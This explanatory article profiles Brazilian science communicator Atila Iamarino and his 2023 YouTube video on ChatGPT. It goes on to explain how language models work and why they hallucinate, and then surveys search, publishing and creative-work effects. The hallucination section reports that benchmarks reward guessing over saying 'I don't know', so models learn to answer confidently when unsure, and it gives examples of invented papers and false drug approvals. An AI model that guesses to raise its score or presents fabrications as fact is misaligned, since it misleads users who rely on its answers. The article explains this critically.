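# Atila Iamarino's YouTube Videos on ChatGPT and Generative AI

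## Who Atila Iamarino is and what he has published on AI

Atila Iamarino is a Brazilian microbiologist who explains science on YouTube. He specialised in virology, left research for full-time science communication in 2015, and became one of Brazil's best-known scientific voices during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. He began covering artificial intelligence in early 2023. According to its description, *Este vídeo não foi feito pelo ChatGPT* (2023) ("This video was not made by ChatGPT") explains how the technology behind ChatGPT works, what it can contribute, and what economic and social risks it brings.

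ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing examples. Another is OpenAI's DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation, noted that only a small group of users had tried ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone for free, in a friendly conversational form. That did a lot to make the public see it as disruptive, though its techniques were not especially new. Millions of people suddenly had access to ChatGPT and wanted to know what it was, which gave science communicators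 a good opportunity to explain it.

### From a blog to the pandemic lives

Iamarino started out writing a blog called Rainha Vermelha ("Red Queen") on the ScienceBlogs network. In a June 2016 interview, published as *Atila Iamarino* (Soares, 2017), he said the blog had only 700 to 1,000 visits on a very good day. He once wrote a post arguing that science was losing its funding because scientists do not communicate, but he said only people in universities, laboratories and research centres read it.

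Iamarino has presented the YouTube channel Nerdologia since 2013, and by the time of the interview it reached about three million people a month. It grew out of a video series by Jovem Nerd, a Brazilian humour site. The site's founders, Alexandre Ottoni and Deive Pazos, designed the channel to succeed commercially, and their production company, Amazing Pixel, owns it. Episodes came out every Thursday at 11 a.m., and Iamarino said that the one time the team missed the slot, the audience took two months to recover. He said he saw Nerdologia as a science channel that sold itself as entertainment, while the company saw it simply as an entertainment channel.

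That arrangement shaped his choice of subjects. Each week he looked for something people already cared about, such as a game, a comic-book character or a public controversy, and worked the science into it. Viewers would ask for an episode on dark matter when he had already covered it in one on teleportation. He accepted this because far fewer people would click on a title about dark matter. An episode ran to about five minutes and could include ten concepts, a few books and three papers. He wanted to show where science entered into a subject, not explain it completely, so that viewers would look for more elsewhere. He assumed they had reached secondary school, since five minutes left no time to explain what DNA is.

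Iamarino called the content elitist because its audience was mostly male (at one point 94%), mostly between 18 and 33, middle class and from the big cities. He also told Soares that he mainly covered "the science that I am", meaning whatever he was already reading and hearing. About 90% of that came from audiobooks and podcasts, most of them in English. For episodes on racism and the age of criminal responsibility, he had plenty of American research but very little from Brazil, and viewers complained about it.

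Iamarino opened a channel under his own name in August 2019. Corte and Tellaroli (2021), in *A Divulgação Científica em Tempos de Pandemia*, followed it from January to March 2020, using subscriber counts from the statistics site Social Blade. Much of what he published in those weeks was live streams, called *lives* in Brazil, usually long and with questions from viewers.

| Week in 2020 | What Iamarino published | New subscribers |
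|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 3 February | 7-minute video asking what would happen if the coronavirus reached Brazil | 10,000 |
| 24 February to 2 March | Live of 1 hour 10 minutes on the first Brazilian case | 12,000 |
| Week of 4 March | Live of 1 hour on rumours about the virus | 7,000 |
| 9 to 16 March | Live of 37 minutes on the declaration of a pandemic; 17-minute video on exponential growth | 70,000 |
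| 16 to 23 March | Three lives, on how the epidemic could unfold in Brazil, what the country had to do, and why to stay at home | 350,000 |

The channel had 176,000 subscribers around the time of the first video and more than a million when Corte and Tellaroli wrote. They found that the livestreams followed a consistent format: Iamarino described the current situation, then presented data from countries further into the epidemic, then gave advice. In several he also took questions from the chat. From 18 March he colour-coded the topics so that people could skip to the part they wanted. The format doesn't explain all of the growth, since the last two weeks in the table are also when Brazilian states began to impose isolation and the country recorded its first deaths. But Iamarino was telling people to stay at home while President Jair Bolsonaro called the disease a "little flu" and asked for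 a return to normal, and that contrast made him a national reference well beyond the audience he had described in 2016.

### The 2023 video and the rest of the record

The ChatGPT video appeared on this personal channel, so Iamarino was no longer following Amazing Pixel's design. He still seems to have chosen the subject by the old method, because people were already talking about ChatGPT by February 2023. The video came out between 23 February and 27 March 2023. The first date is that of the latest dated reference in its description, a *Forbes* article on rival chatbots, and the second appears on a copy of the description on another website.

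Iamarino wrote and presented the video. Paloma Sato directed and produced it, Marcelo K. Sato Caramelo supported the content production, Giulia Donadio did the images, animation and thumbnail, and Dener Yukio edited. Given the editing and animation credits, it was evidently a produced video and not a livestream. The description includes a joke about the title, that ChatGPT did not make the video but an AI did make the thumbnail. It doesn't name the image generator, and since Donadio is also credited with the thumbnail, a person presumably chose and prepared the picture.

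The description ends with fifteen references, including three research papers, several news reports, a *New Yorker* essay and the web pages of a few writing tools. The only one in Portuguese is a news item from the technology site Tecnoblog about the threat to Google's business. Seven years after Iamarino told Soares how much he depended on science in English, he still depends on it, and this matters more in a video where he promises to cover economic and social risks. Brazilian viewers could learn how chatbots work from the research he listed, but hardly anything in the list concerns Brazilian jobs, schools or publishers.

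Only this written description of the 2023 video was available, not a recording or transcript. The description and references show which subjects the video covered and which sources its script could have drawn on, but not what Iamarino said about those subjects. An incomplete search, which did not cover titles about image generators, found no other video or livestream by him on AI, though he may well have made some.

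In September 2026, Band's news item *Átila Iamarino é destaque na II Feira InterCOCEN gratuita em Campinas* announced Iamarino as a main attraction of a free science fair organised by the state university in Campinas. He was to give a talk for teenagers on reading information critically and fighting disinformation.

### The audience for AI on Brazilian YouTube

It is not known how many people watched the ChatGPT video or who they were. The best source on the AI videos that surrounded it on YouTube is *O debate sobre Inteligência Artificial no YouTube* (Ituassu, Santos Junior and colleagues, 2023), a study from PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro. The team collected 13,506 videos with "inteligência artificial" in the title and kept the 1,297 that were in Portuguese and had more than a thousand views. The method section gives the period as January to July 2022, but this is evidently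 a mistake, since the charts and findings are all about 2023.

Views peaked at 10.9 million in July, the last of the seven months of data, so the figures don't show whether or when interest later fell. The team connected the growth with ChatGPT, whose iPhone app came out in May and Android app in July. The counts of product names also point to ChatGPT, with 2,800 mentions compared with 79 for Bard, Google's rival chatbot, 23 for the image generator Midjourney and nine for DALL-E.

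Short videos did best. Among the most-viewed channels, those that used Shorts, YouTube's vertical format of 15 to 60 seconds, gathered 10.4 million views, against 6.3 million for channels that kept to the traditional format. The team also followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next, which brought in material from outside the original sample, and found three clusters:

- AI and society, with 94 million views
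- tutorials, with 75 million
- AI and art, mostly music, with 26 million

Much of the first was comedy, with invented scenes and dubbed voices, although it sounds like where an explainer such as Iamarino's would belong. Longer treatments also drew viewers. One episode of the podcast Inteligência Ltda., broadcast in May 2023 with guests discussing AI's uses and dangers, had 1.5 million views.

Ituassu and colleagues searched for titles containing "inteligência artificial", so they missed Iamarino's video, whose title names only ChatGPT. The sample probably misses many other explainers for the same reason, since ChatGPT was so widely discussed that year. It is better evidence of what a viewer curious about AI would have come across than of how much science communicators explained the subject. A scripted video with a reading list had to compete with one-minute jokes and guides to making money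 from cryptocurrency.

### Alura, B3 and Shell

The description of the ChatGPT video links to the channel's paid membership and to Alura, a company that sells technology courses. The Alura link's address contains the word "influencer" and Iamarino's name, which suggests a commercial arrangement, but the description has no information on whether Alura paid for the link or on what terms.

Sponsorships had already drawn him criticism once, and would again. Schmidt describes both disputes in *Credibilidade na balança*, a March 2025 article in Pesquisa FAPESP. In 2020 Nerdologia published *O livre mercado é um computador* ("The free market is a computer"), a video sponsored by B3, the Brazilian stock exchange, and the broker Nova Futura Investimentos. The video compared markets with ant colonies to explain how prices move, and drew criticism for favourably contrasting the free market with "socialism".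 A 2022 study in the journal *Revista Fronteiras*, which Schmidt summarises, sorted the reactions on X into four kinds. Some people questioned a biologist's authority on economics, some attacked him for supposed neoliberal views, some thought the video conflicted with his record against disinformation, and some objected to B3's money as such.

The second, bigger dispute was over three videos Iamarino made for the oil company Shell in September and October 2024. They were labelled as a paid partnership and covered Shell's ethanol, the difficulty of replacing fossil fuels, and the company's skill in producing petroleum derivatives. In the last video, he said that Shell had the technology to extract oil safely, "offering vital energy and helping to power lives". It went up on 16 October and had more than 3,000 comments by the next day, many of them hostile. The comments were later closed, but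 the videos stayed online. Some critics accused him of climate denial. Schmidt disagrees, since the videos neither dispute nor play down fossil fuels' role in the climate crisis. The more common complaint was that he had taken money to endorse a company whose main business emits greenhouse gases.

Luiz Bento, a biologist and science communicator, supported that complaint by arguing that the public hears a science communicator's message as if it had scientific approval. Lending that credibility to a company whose practices ignore the evidence is therefore an ethical problem, in his view, even when the content is clearly labelled as paid. Brazil's advertising self-regulation council, Conar, has told influencers since 2021 to label paid content, but its guide leaves conflicts of interest to each person's judgement. Clive Cookson, a science journalist at the *Financial Times*, worried instead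 about people who use a scientific reputation to advertise things outside their own field.

Iamarino did not answer the magazine's requests for an interview, so the arguments for taking money from companies come from other people. Laura Marise, who runs the science project Nunca Vi 1 Cientista with Ana Bonassa, said it was a romantic idea that anyone could live on YouTube's payments and followers' donations, because views drop in some months and the algorithm changes. Marise and Bonassa left research in 2022 to do this work full time, and in 2024 they lent their image to 40 campaigns. Sabine Righetti, a journalist at the State University of Campinas, said Brazil has few ways of funding science communication. She argued that if private companies are going to pay somebody on social media, it had better be a serious science communicator with clear rules about whose money to take.

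This is a good argument for having sponsors but a much weaker one for having Shell. Under Righetti's own rules, communicators would decide in advance to refuse support that contradicts the evidence or belongs to a field they have not mastered. Sponsorship from B3 fairly plainly breaks the second rule. César Favacho, a biologist with a following on TikTok, turned down a mining company in 2023 after asking colleagues, although the money would have helped him.

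Alura's sponsorship is a milder case than B3's or Shell's, where the sponsor's business was the subject of the video. Alura sells courses and does not make ChatGPT, but it still has an indirect interest because viewers who come away thinking that computing is about to change their working lives are more likely to become customers, even if the video never praises Alura. Claims in the video about jobs or the need to retrain therefore deserve extra care. The sponsorship is not evidence that Alura saw the script or that anything in it is wrong, and the description promises to cover risks as well as benefits, which advertisements don't usually do. The 2020 complaint about authority would apply even without a sponsor, since a virologist is no more a specialist in language models than in stock markets. The fifteen references are more useful than the Alura link for assessing that complaint, because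 anyone can check an explanation of ChatGPT against them.

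## How the 2023 video explains ChatGPT and its errors

The main sources in Iamarino's reference list that help explain how ChatGPT works, and why some of what it writes is false, are Google's 2020 paper on a chatbot called Meena, a 2022 paper on a biomedical model called BioGPT, and an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He may not have made all of their points on camera, but together they cover most of what a careful viewer could have learned about ChatGPT in early 2023.

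### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens in advance, about 8,000 for Meena and 42,384 for BioGPT, and software splits all text into those tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones in odd places. "DEEPSEEK", for instance, can become D, EEP, SEE and K. The model therefore doesn't process words letter by letter, which is one reason chatbots have had trouble counting letters.

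The network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for each new token, until it picks one that marks the end.

During training, the network processes real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine the scores, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This doesn't require anyone to label the text as true or false. For this reason, Marcelo Finger, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, said in Pesquisa FAPESP's *ChatGPT ushers in a new era in human-computer interaction* that ChatGPT "has no commitment to the truth".

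The program doesn't have to pick the most probable token. In the Meena paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues control the choice with a setting called temperature, T. They divide each token's score z by T, so its probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of about 67%. At 0.5 that rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%, which gives the less likely tokens more of a chance. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers. OpenAI explains this in a Portuguese guide for teenagers, adding that ChatGPT composes a new reply each time rather than fetching a stored one.

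The Google team showed the benefit of randomness by asking Meena why it liked the ocean. When the program searched for the most probable complete reply, it produced near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Random sampling produced much more varied replies, including one that described moving to Hawaii a year earlier and studying marine biology at college. This reply is livelier but false, since Meena is a program and had done neither. Meena was trained on social media conversations, in which many people write such things about themselves.

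### Meena and perplexity

Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. Its training data was 40 billion words of public social media conversation, arranged as 867 million examples that each paired a reply with up to seven earlier messages. Its only training objective was to predict the next token well, as measured by perplexity.

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For example (this one is not from the video), if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is the cube root of that, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The best version of Meena reached 10.2, with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens.

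Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good conversation, so Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers judge the replies. The workers decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is also specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. In open conversation, Meena scored 72%, or 79% with a filter and a tuned way of choosing replies. People talking to each other scored 86%, and Mitsuku, an older chatbot that relied on hand-built components, scored 56%.

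More importantly, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these scores across different versions of Meena. Training a network to predict text better also improved its conversation, without anyone writing rules for dialogue. The team had not expected such a close link and did not know whether it would continue at lower perplexities. However, the link was with talk that sounded sensible. The crowd workers were supposed to reject factual errors, but they were using common sense to judge what was mostly small talk.

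Meena's raters only graded finished models, but OpenAI also used human ratings to train ChatGPT. People write sample answers and rank several answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted rankings. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. Without it, a model may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

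*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits this training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It also reproduces OpenAI's data on a side effect. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well. Iamarino's list includes no research paper on this step, which is odd because so much of ChatGPT's manner comes from it.

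### BioGPT and the drug for Covid

*BioGPT* is the reference closest to Iamarino's own field. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained BioGPT, a model with 347 million parameters, from scratch on the titles and abstracts of 15 million biomedical papers. They used only biomedical papers because general models, even the much larger GPT-3, had done poorly on biomedical tasks. After further training on sample questions, BioGPT scored 78.2% on the PubMedQA test, where the previous best was 72.2%.

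Each PubMedQA item gives the model a research question and an abstract, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. It tests reading, since the evidence is in the abstract. When Luo and colleagues had BioGPT write freely, the results were much worse than they seem to have noticed. Given the opening words "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is", BioGPT continued with hydroxychloroquine. It then generated claims that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug for Covid patients in March 2020, and that the European Medicines Agency had done so in April and again in May.

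Neither agency did. The American one issued an emergency authorisation that March and withdrew it in June, and the European one never approved the drug for Covid. BioGPT's answer is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fluently as a true one. False statements on this subject did harm in Brazil. Luo and colleagues reported the answer as a success because MedlinePlus, an American government health site, mentions the drug. They also had BioGPT write about the Omicron variant, which appeared after its training data ended. They acknowledged that the model had no information about Omicron, but credited it with writing more fluent and relevant text than GPT-2.

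The practice of training models only on biomedical text did not last long. *BioMedGPT* (2023) added biomedical training to a general chat model, Meta's Llama 2, and matched human experts on PubMedQA within a year of BioGPT's publication.

### Chiang's photocopier

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) offers a non-mathematical explanation of such errors. In 2013, a German construction company found that its Xerox photocopier had altered a floor plan. The original listed the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy listed all three as 14.13. Modern copiers scan a page and compress the image to save space. This one had found three patches that looked alike, stored one, and printed it in all three places. Such compression is lossy, meaning that it discards detail and rebuilds an approximation, while lossless compression restores the original exactly.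 Because the wrong numbers were legible, the error was harder to notice than a blurred printout would have been.

Chiang then imagines compressing the text of the web into a hundredth of the space it needs. A program could do this by storing statistical regularities instead of the words. It would answer questions with the gist because the exact wording would be lost. Chiang argues that ChatGPT is much like this program. With 99% of the original discarded, much of any reconstruction has to be invented, and the invented parts don't stand out because the grammar is always good. Readers can find the mistakes only by comparing the answer with the web or with what they already know.

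The errors that Brazilians were collecting at the time fit this explanation well. ChatGPT told Pesquisa FAPESP that Brazil had two Nobel laureates and that one of them, the public-health pioneer Oswaldo Cruz, had won in 2008, though he died in 1917. When Finger asked for studies in his own field, diagnosing illness from patients' voices, ChatGPT listed papers that didn't exist, with authors, years and journals.

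The essay also argues that very good compression might require something like understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could then do any other sum as well. But GPT-3, which almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, was right only 10% of the time with five digits. Its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1, even though explanations of carrying are all over the web. Chiang concluded that GPT-3 had a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and probably of economics and everything else too. He thought people credit it with more because it paraphrases, and a student who puts an idea in her own words seems to have grasped it. A chatbot that could only quote would seem like a search engine.

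A week later, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, praised the essay but disputed the kind of compression. The post treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training takes the randomness out, as a factory takes the water out of orange juice, and generation puts some back. This is closer to how sampling with a temperature works. Unlike the copied floor plan, a newly sampled sentence has no original, so a false one need not be a damaged version of anything on the web.

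### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, turned that idea into a theorem. They assume that every statement in the training data is true, and ask whether a model would still produce false ones. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting plausible statements, half of them true and half false, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts as valid whatever it gives more than a certain probability. Roughly, and leaving out two terms that are usually small:

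share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

When facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, a model can learn to tell valid answers from invalid ones and makes few errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model can't work it out from the name, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least a fifth wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who saw that when many items in a sample appear only once, there must be many others that haven't appeared at all. When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for his own birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three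 attempts, although he had told it to answer only if it knew.

Like Chiang's compression analogy, the theorem implies that errors should be expected, but in a narrower set of cases. The analogy suggests that everything a model says is slightly unreliable, while the theorem predicts that it will get Einstein's birthday right and an obscure person's wrong.

It leaves open why a chatbot doesn't just say it doesn't know, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore one that admits when it is unsure, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. The Meena evaluation already had this bias. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" got zero for specificity, which is reasonable for small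 talk but not for medicine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

OpenAI has some interest in a diagnosis that blames tests used across the whole field, but the arithmetic about guessing on those tests is correct regardless. Kalai and colleagues also conclude that hallucination is inevitable only in models that have had no training beyond predicting text. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a fixed list, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It shows that hallucination can be avoided in principle, although the program would be too limited to be useful as a chatbot.

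Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, take the opposite view. They hold that the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, must always produce a fluent continuation and has no grounding in lived experience, so additions can mask hallucination but never cure it. A falling error rate can't refute this, since they would count it as masking, but it still matters a great deal to users. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) observes that even the most sophisticated models still hallucinate routinely, and studies mathematically how much more an algorithm can generate if it may make errors at a given rate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests for errors in which a familiar association between words overrides a condition stated in the question, a problem that has little to do with lost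 detail.

### Error rates in late 2026

Chiang wrote that it was unclear whether a model could stop fabricating and still rephrase, and that we would probably find out soon. The best available measure is AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the top score was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, so even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. According to the company, only three models scored above zero. By late 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

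The "hallucination rate" on the same page is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% doesn't mean that 11% of its answers are false. Together with its score of 54, the rate implies that out of 100 questions the model gets about 59 right and fewer than five wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers, over four times as many as Gemini. This is much what Kalai and colleagues would predict, since Fable 5.1 would come first on a test that counted only right answers.

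Unlike a photocopier, a model can learn to decline to answer. The advice to check answers against another source still applies, especially for obscure facts, because the remaining errors read as smoothly as before.

### What has and hasn't lasted

The account of tokens and probabilities is still right. People often concluded from it that a program which predicts the next word cannot reason, and Finger told Pesquisa FAPESP in 2023 that ChatGPT was "incapable of reasoning", but that conclusion has not held up. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. The same company's R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1 also produces one token at a time, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers likewise produce one word at a time.

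Chiang's argument from arithmetic has held up worst. By late 2026 AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A compressed copy of the web, however sharp, wouldn't contain a proof that nobody had written. Chiang could reply that the models were interpolating between known techniques, his explanation for ChatGPT's account of a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. But mathematicians combine known techniques too, and if interpolation can produce new theorems, calling it that no longer tells us much about what a model can't do. His calculator example explains the results better. A model can learn the rules of mathematics and apply them to new cases, but there are no such rules for birthdays, so the same system can prove a theorem and get a minor politician's date of birth wrong.

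He also said his analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as the text they learned from, and good enough to train new models. Developers now train models on other models' output, a practice called distillation, but this only partly meets his condition. Distillation typically passes abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one, and the stronger model's text can still be worse than the text it learned from.

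Chiang's case against using these systems no longer depends on their factual errors. When he came to São Paulo in August 2025 to give a talk on AI and storytelling, he told Ney (2025) that he was a sort of "LLM vegan" who avoided large language models because of their environmental impact, the exploitation of workers and the theft of intellectual property. He would not write with an ethical one either, because writing is how he finds out what he thinks. He said AI could not make art, which for him requires effort, intention and a connection between people, though he expected it to help filmmakers who lack money. He also called "artificial intelligence" an almost inaccurate name for the technology, since it has no goals or desires, unlike the machines of science fiction. That is a reasonable complaint about the marketing, but a system without desires can still solve problems that mathematicians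 had been unable to solve.

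## What Brazilian viewers were told to expect, and what happened

According to its description, the 2023 video presents chatbots as a possible turning point in how people use the internet and computers, and covers the economic and social risks. The references Iamarino listed are more specific, covering Google's hold on web search, a surge of machine-written stories and books, scriptwriting with a language model, and how quickly people took up ChatGPT. Six searches found nothing else in which he addresses AI and jobs, regulation or catastrophic risk. These expectations therefore come from his sources, and he may have been more or less worried than they suggest.

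### Google and web search

The December 2022 Tecnoblog item in the list was about Google realising that ChatGPT put its business model at risk. A month later, *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* (Edwards, 2023) relayed a *New York Times* report that Google's founders had held several emergency meetings with executives about the chatbot. Google thought the chatbot could threaten its $149 billion search business.

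An article in The Conversation in early 2023 argued that Google's advertising income was at greater risk than its position as the leading search engine. Google earns money when people click on advertisements in its search results, and someone who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at those results. Iamarino's list includes a page of statistics on Google's advertising revenue, so the video probably made a similar point. Google's first response went badly when its own chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement. Fortune described the six months after ChatGPT's launch as frantic for the company.

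Google then put AI answers into search. AI Overviews are machine-written summaries at the top of the results page, and AI Mode lets the user continue in conversation. Google reported in its 2025 *Q3 earnings call* that AI Overviews led people to search more, especially younger people, and that AI Mode had over 75 million daily users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that people used search more in that quarter than ever before. Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that search revenue was still growing at 17% a year in April to June. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, put that quarter's search revenue at $63.3 billion. Four such quarters would come to about $253 billion, roughly 70% more than the revenue of the search business the founders had met to defend.

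The reports were right that chatbots would change search, but Google has not lost its business to them. The alarm was still reasonable, because chatbots did threaten Google if it kept showing only a list of links, and the alarm is probably part of why Google now does more than that. Executives have every reason to describe AI as good for search, so revenue is more reliable evidence than their remarks about usage.

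The revenue figures don't show what happened to the websites that AI answers draw on. If people read the summary without visiting those sites, the loss falls on publishers rather than Google. In the same quarter, Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites and apps fell by 1%. Fewer visits to those sites could explain this, but so small a drop could have many causes.

### Machine-written stories and AI-made videos

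Two of Iamarino's references cover people using chatbots to produce writing in bulk. "A Concerning Trend" is about *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, and a Reuters report from February 2023 describes a boom in AI-written e-books on Amazon. A chatbot can write a story in seconds, but an editor takes as long as ever to read one. Editors do that extra reading at a magazine, but customers have to sort through the books themselves in a store where authors publish their own work.

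By 2026 the same worry applied to video. *Caracterização Orientada a Dados de Canais de Inteligência Artificial Generativa no YouTube*, by Machado and Couto da Silva of the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), compared 100 English-language channels that openly used generative AI in their finished videos with 100 that showed no sign of it. The researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest channels in batches of up to 25 and checked every suggestion by hand. They collected data on 26,758 videos published between June 2025 and May 2026, and counted any video of up to three minutes, except live streams, as a Short.

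| Median channel | Openly AI-made | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.75 years | 10 years |
| Subscribers | 12,250 | 47,400 |
| Videos published in the 12 months | 63.5 | 109 |
| Shorts as a share of videos | 53.4% | 8.6% |
| Views per subscriber, longer videos | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Likes per 100 views, longer videos | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per 1,000 views, longer videos | 1.8 | 7.0 |

The AI channels published fewer videos than the others, the opposite of what *Clarkesworld*'s experience would suggest. They also published less regularly, in bursts with long pauses between them, and Machado and Couto da Silva think their owners may be chasing trends. But the sample included only channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, and only AI channels that were open about how they made their videos. It therefore left out people who upload hundreds of clips that almost nobody watches, and people who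 hide their use of AI. These uploaders are the most similar to the people who sent machine-written stories to magazines.

AI channels got more than twice as many views per subscriber on longer videos, but old channels have a lower ratio because many of their subscribers stopped watching years ago. When the researchers divided each channel's total views by its age in days, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

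The large gap in likes and comments may mean that people watch AI videos without caring much about them, or that viewers respond more to a presenter. The comparison channels all had real people regularly on screen, because the researchers excluded channels made up mostly of animation, video games or landscapes. A comparison with hand-drawn animation would help to separate the two explanations.

The study also doesn't measure how much of YouTube is AI-made. YouTube has a field where creators can declare realistic synthetic content, but it was blank for every video in the sample, so the researchers couldn't use it. The 100 AI channels' videos from that year had 731 million views, which shows that such channels can reach a large audience. A count of AI channels would miss much everyday use of AI anyway. Machado and Couto da Silva, for example, disclosed that they used Claude and ChatGPT to revise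 their text and help with their code. If Iamarino's 2023 video, which has a human presenter and an AI thumbnail, had been in English, his channel would probably have been placed in the comparison group.

### Dramatron and creative work

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) tested a writing program, Dramatron, with theatre and film professionals. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The best language models of the time could process only about 1,500 words at once, so the beginning of a play would drop out of a model's input long before it reached the end.

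Dramatron worked around this by writing from the top down. The writer supplies a log line, about a sentence long, that summarizes the central conflict. The program uses it to generate a title and a list of characters, then an outline of the scenes, then descriptions of the places, and then the dialogue. The outline is short enough for the model to process all at once, which keeps the last scene connected to the first. At each step the writer can edit the text, ask for another version or have the program continue.

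Fifteen professionals, paid £100 an hour, wrote scripts with Dramatron in sessions of about two hours, and 13 of them then filled in a questionnaire. Twelve said Dramatron's responses surprised them, 11 found it helpful and 10 enjoyed using it. Only six were proud of the result, and more than half did not feel that the script was theirs.

Most participants liked seeing the shape of a whole story early and being able to step in at any level. They thought it would help with writer's block, and some enjoyed suggestions so odd that no person would have made them. They complained mostly about the writing. Characters announced what they felt, which left no subtext for an actor to play, and often lacked any motive. The dialogue was repetitive, including a whole scene about a broken boiler. Several participants noticed that the female characters existed mainly in relation to the men, and one remarked,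 "I am less sexist than the computer". Characters could also contradict themselves, because Dramatron wrote each scene's dialogue without using the dialogue from earlier scenes.

People from film and television rated Dramatron higher than people from theatre did. Two playwrights explained that they start from a theme and often find their characters last, whereas Dramatron needs a one-sentence plot to start.

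Five of the scripts were performed at a theatre festival in Edmonton, Canada, in August 2022. The director had edited them, and the actors, experienced improvisers, read only the first half of each and made up the ending. The show is therefore weaker evidence than one reviewer suggested in writing that it "proves that artificial intelligence can in fact write a hit Fringe play". The sessions are good evidence of what professionals thought of an early tool, but they can't show whether it saved time or improved anyone's work, because nobody wrote a second script without Dramatron for comparison.

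Current models no longer have this technical problem, because they can read an entire screenplay at once instead of writing each scene without seeing the others. The participants' economic worry remains more relevant. The two playwrights said such a tool would free artists from writing formulaic scripts but would also take away work. Another participant thought it would suit an average Hollywood film or television series. Writers often get their start on formulaic scripts, so losing that work would hurt newcomers most.

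Accounts from Brazil differ on what has happened. In an interview with Correio da Manhã (2025), someone whose company makes videos with AI and sells courses described hiring a former Uber driver who, a year earlier, had no ambition to work in audiovisual production and now earned more than he had as a driver. The interviewee accepted that AI would replace some jobs but insisted that there must always be a person behind it. This is a single case, and the interviewee has an interest in promoting the courses. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis takes the opposite view in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026). He says human work is disappearing in journalism, graphic arts, illustration and audiovisual production, but gives no figures.

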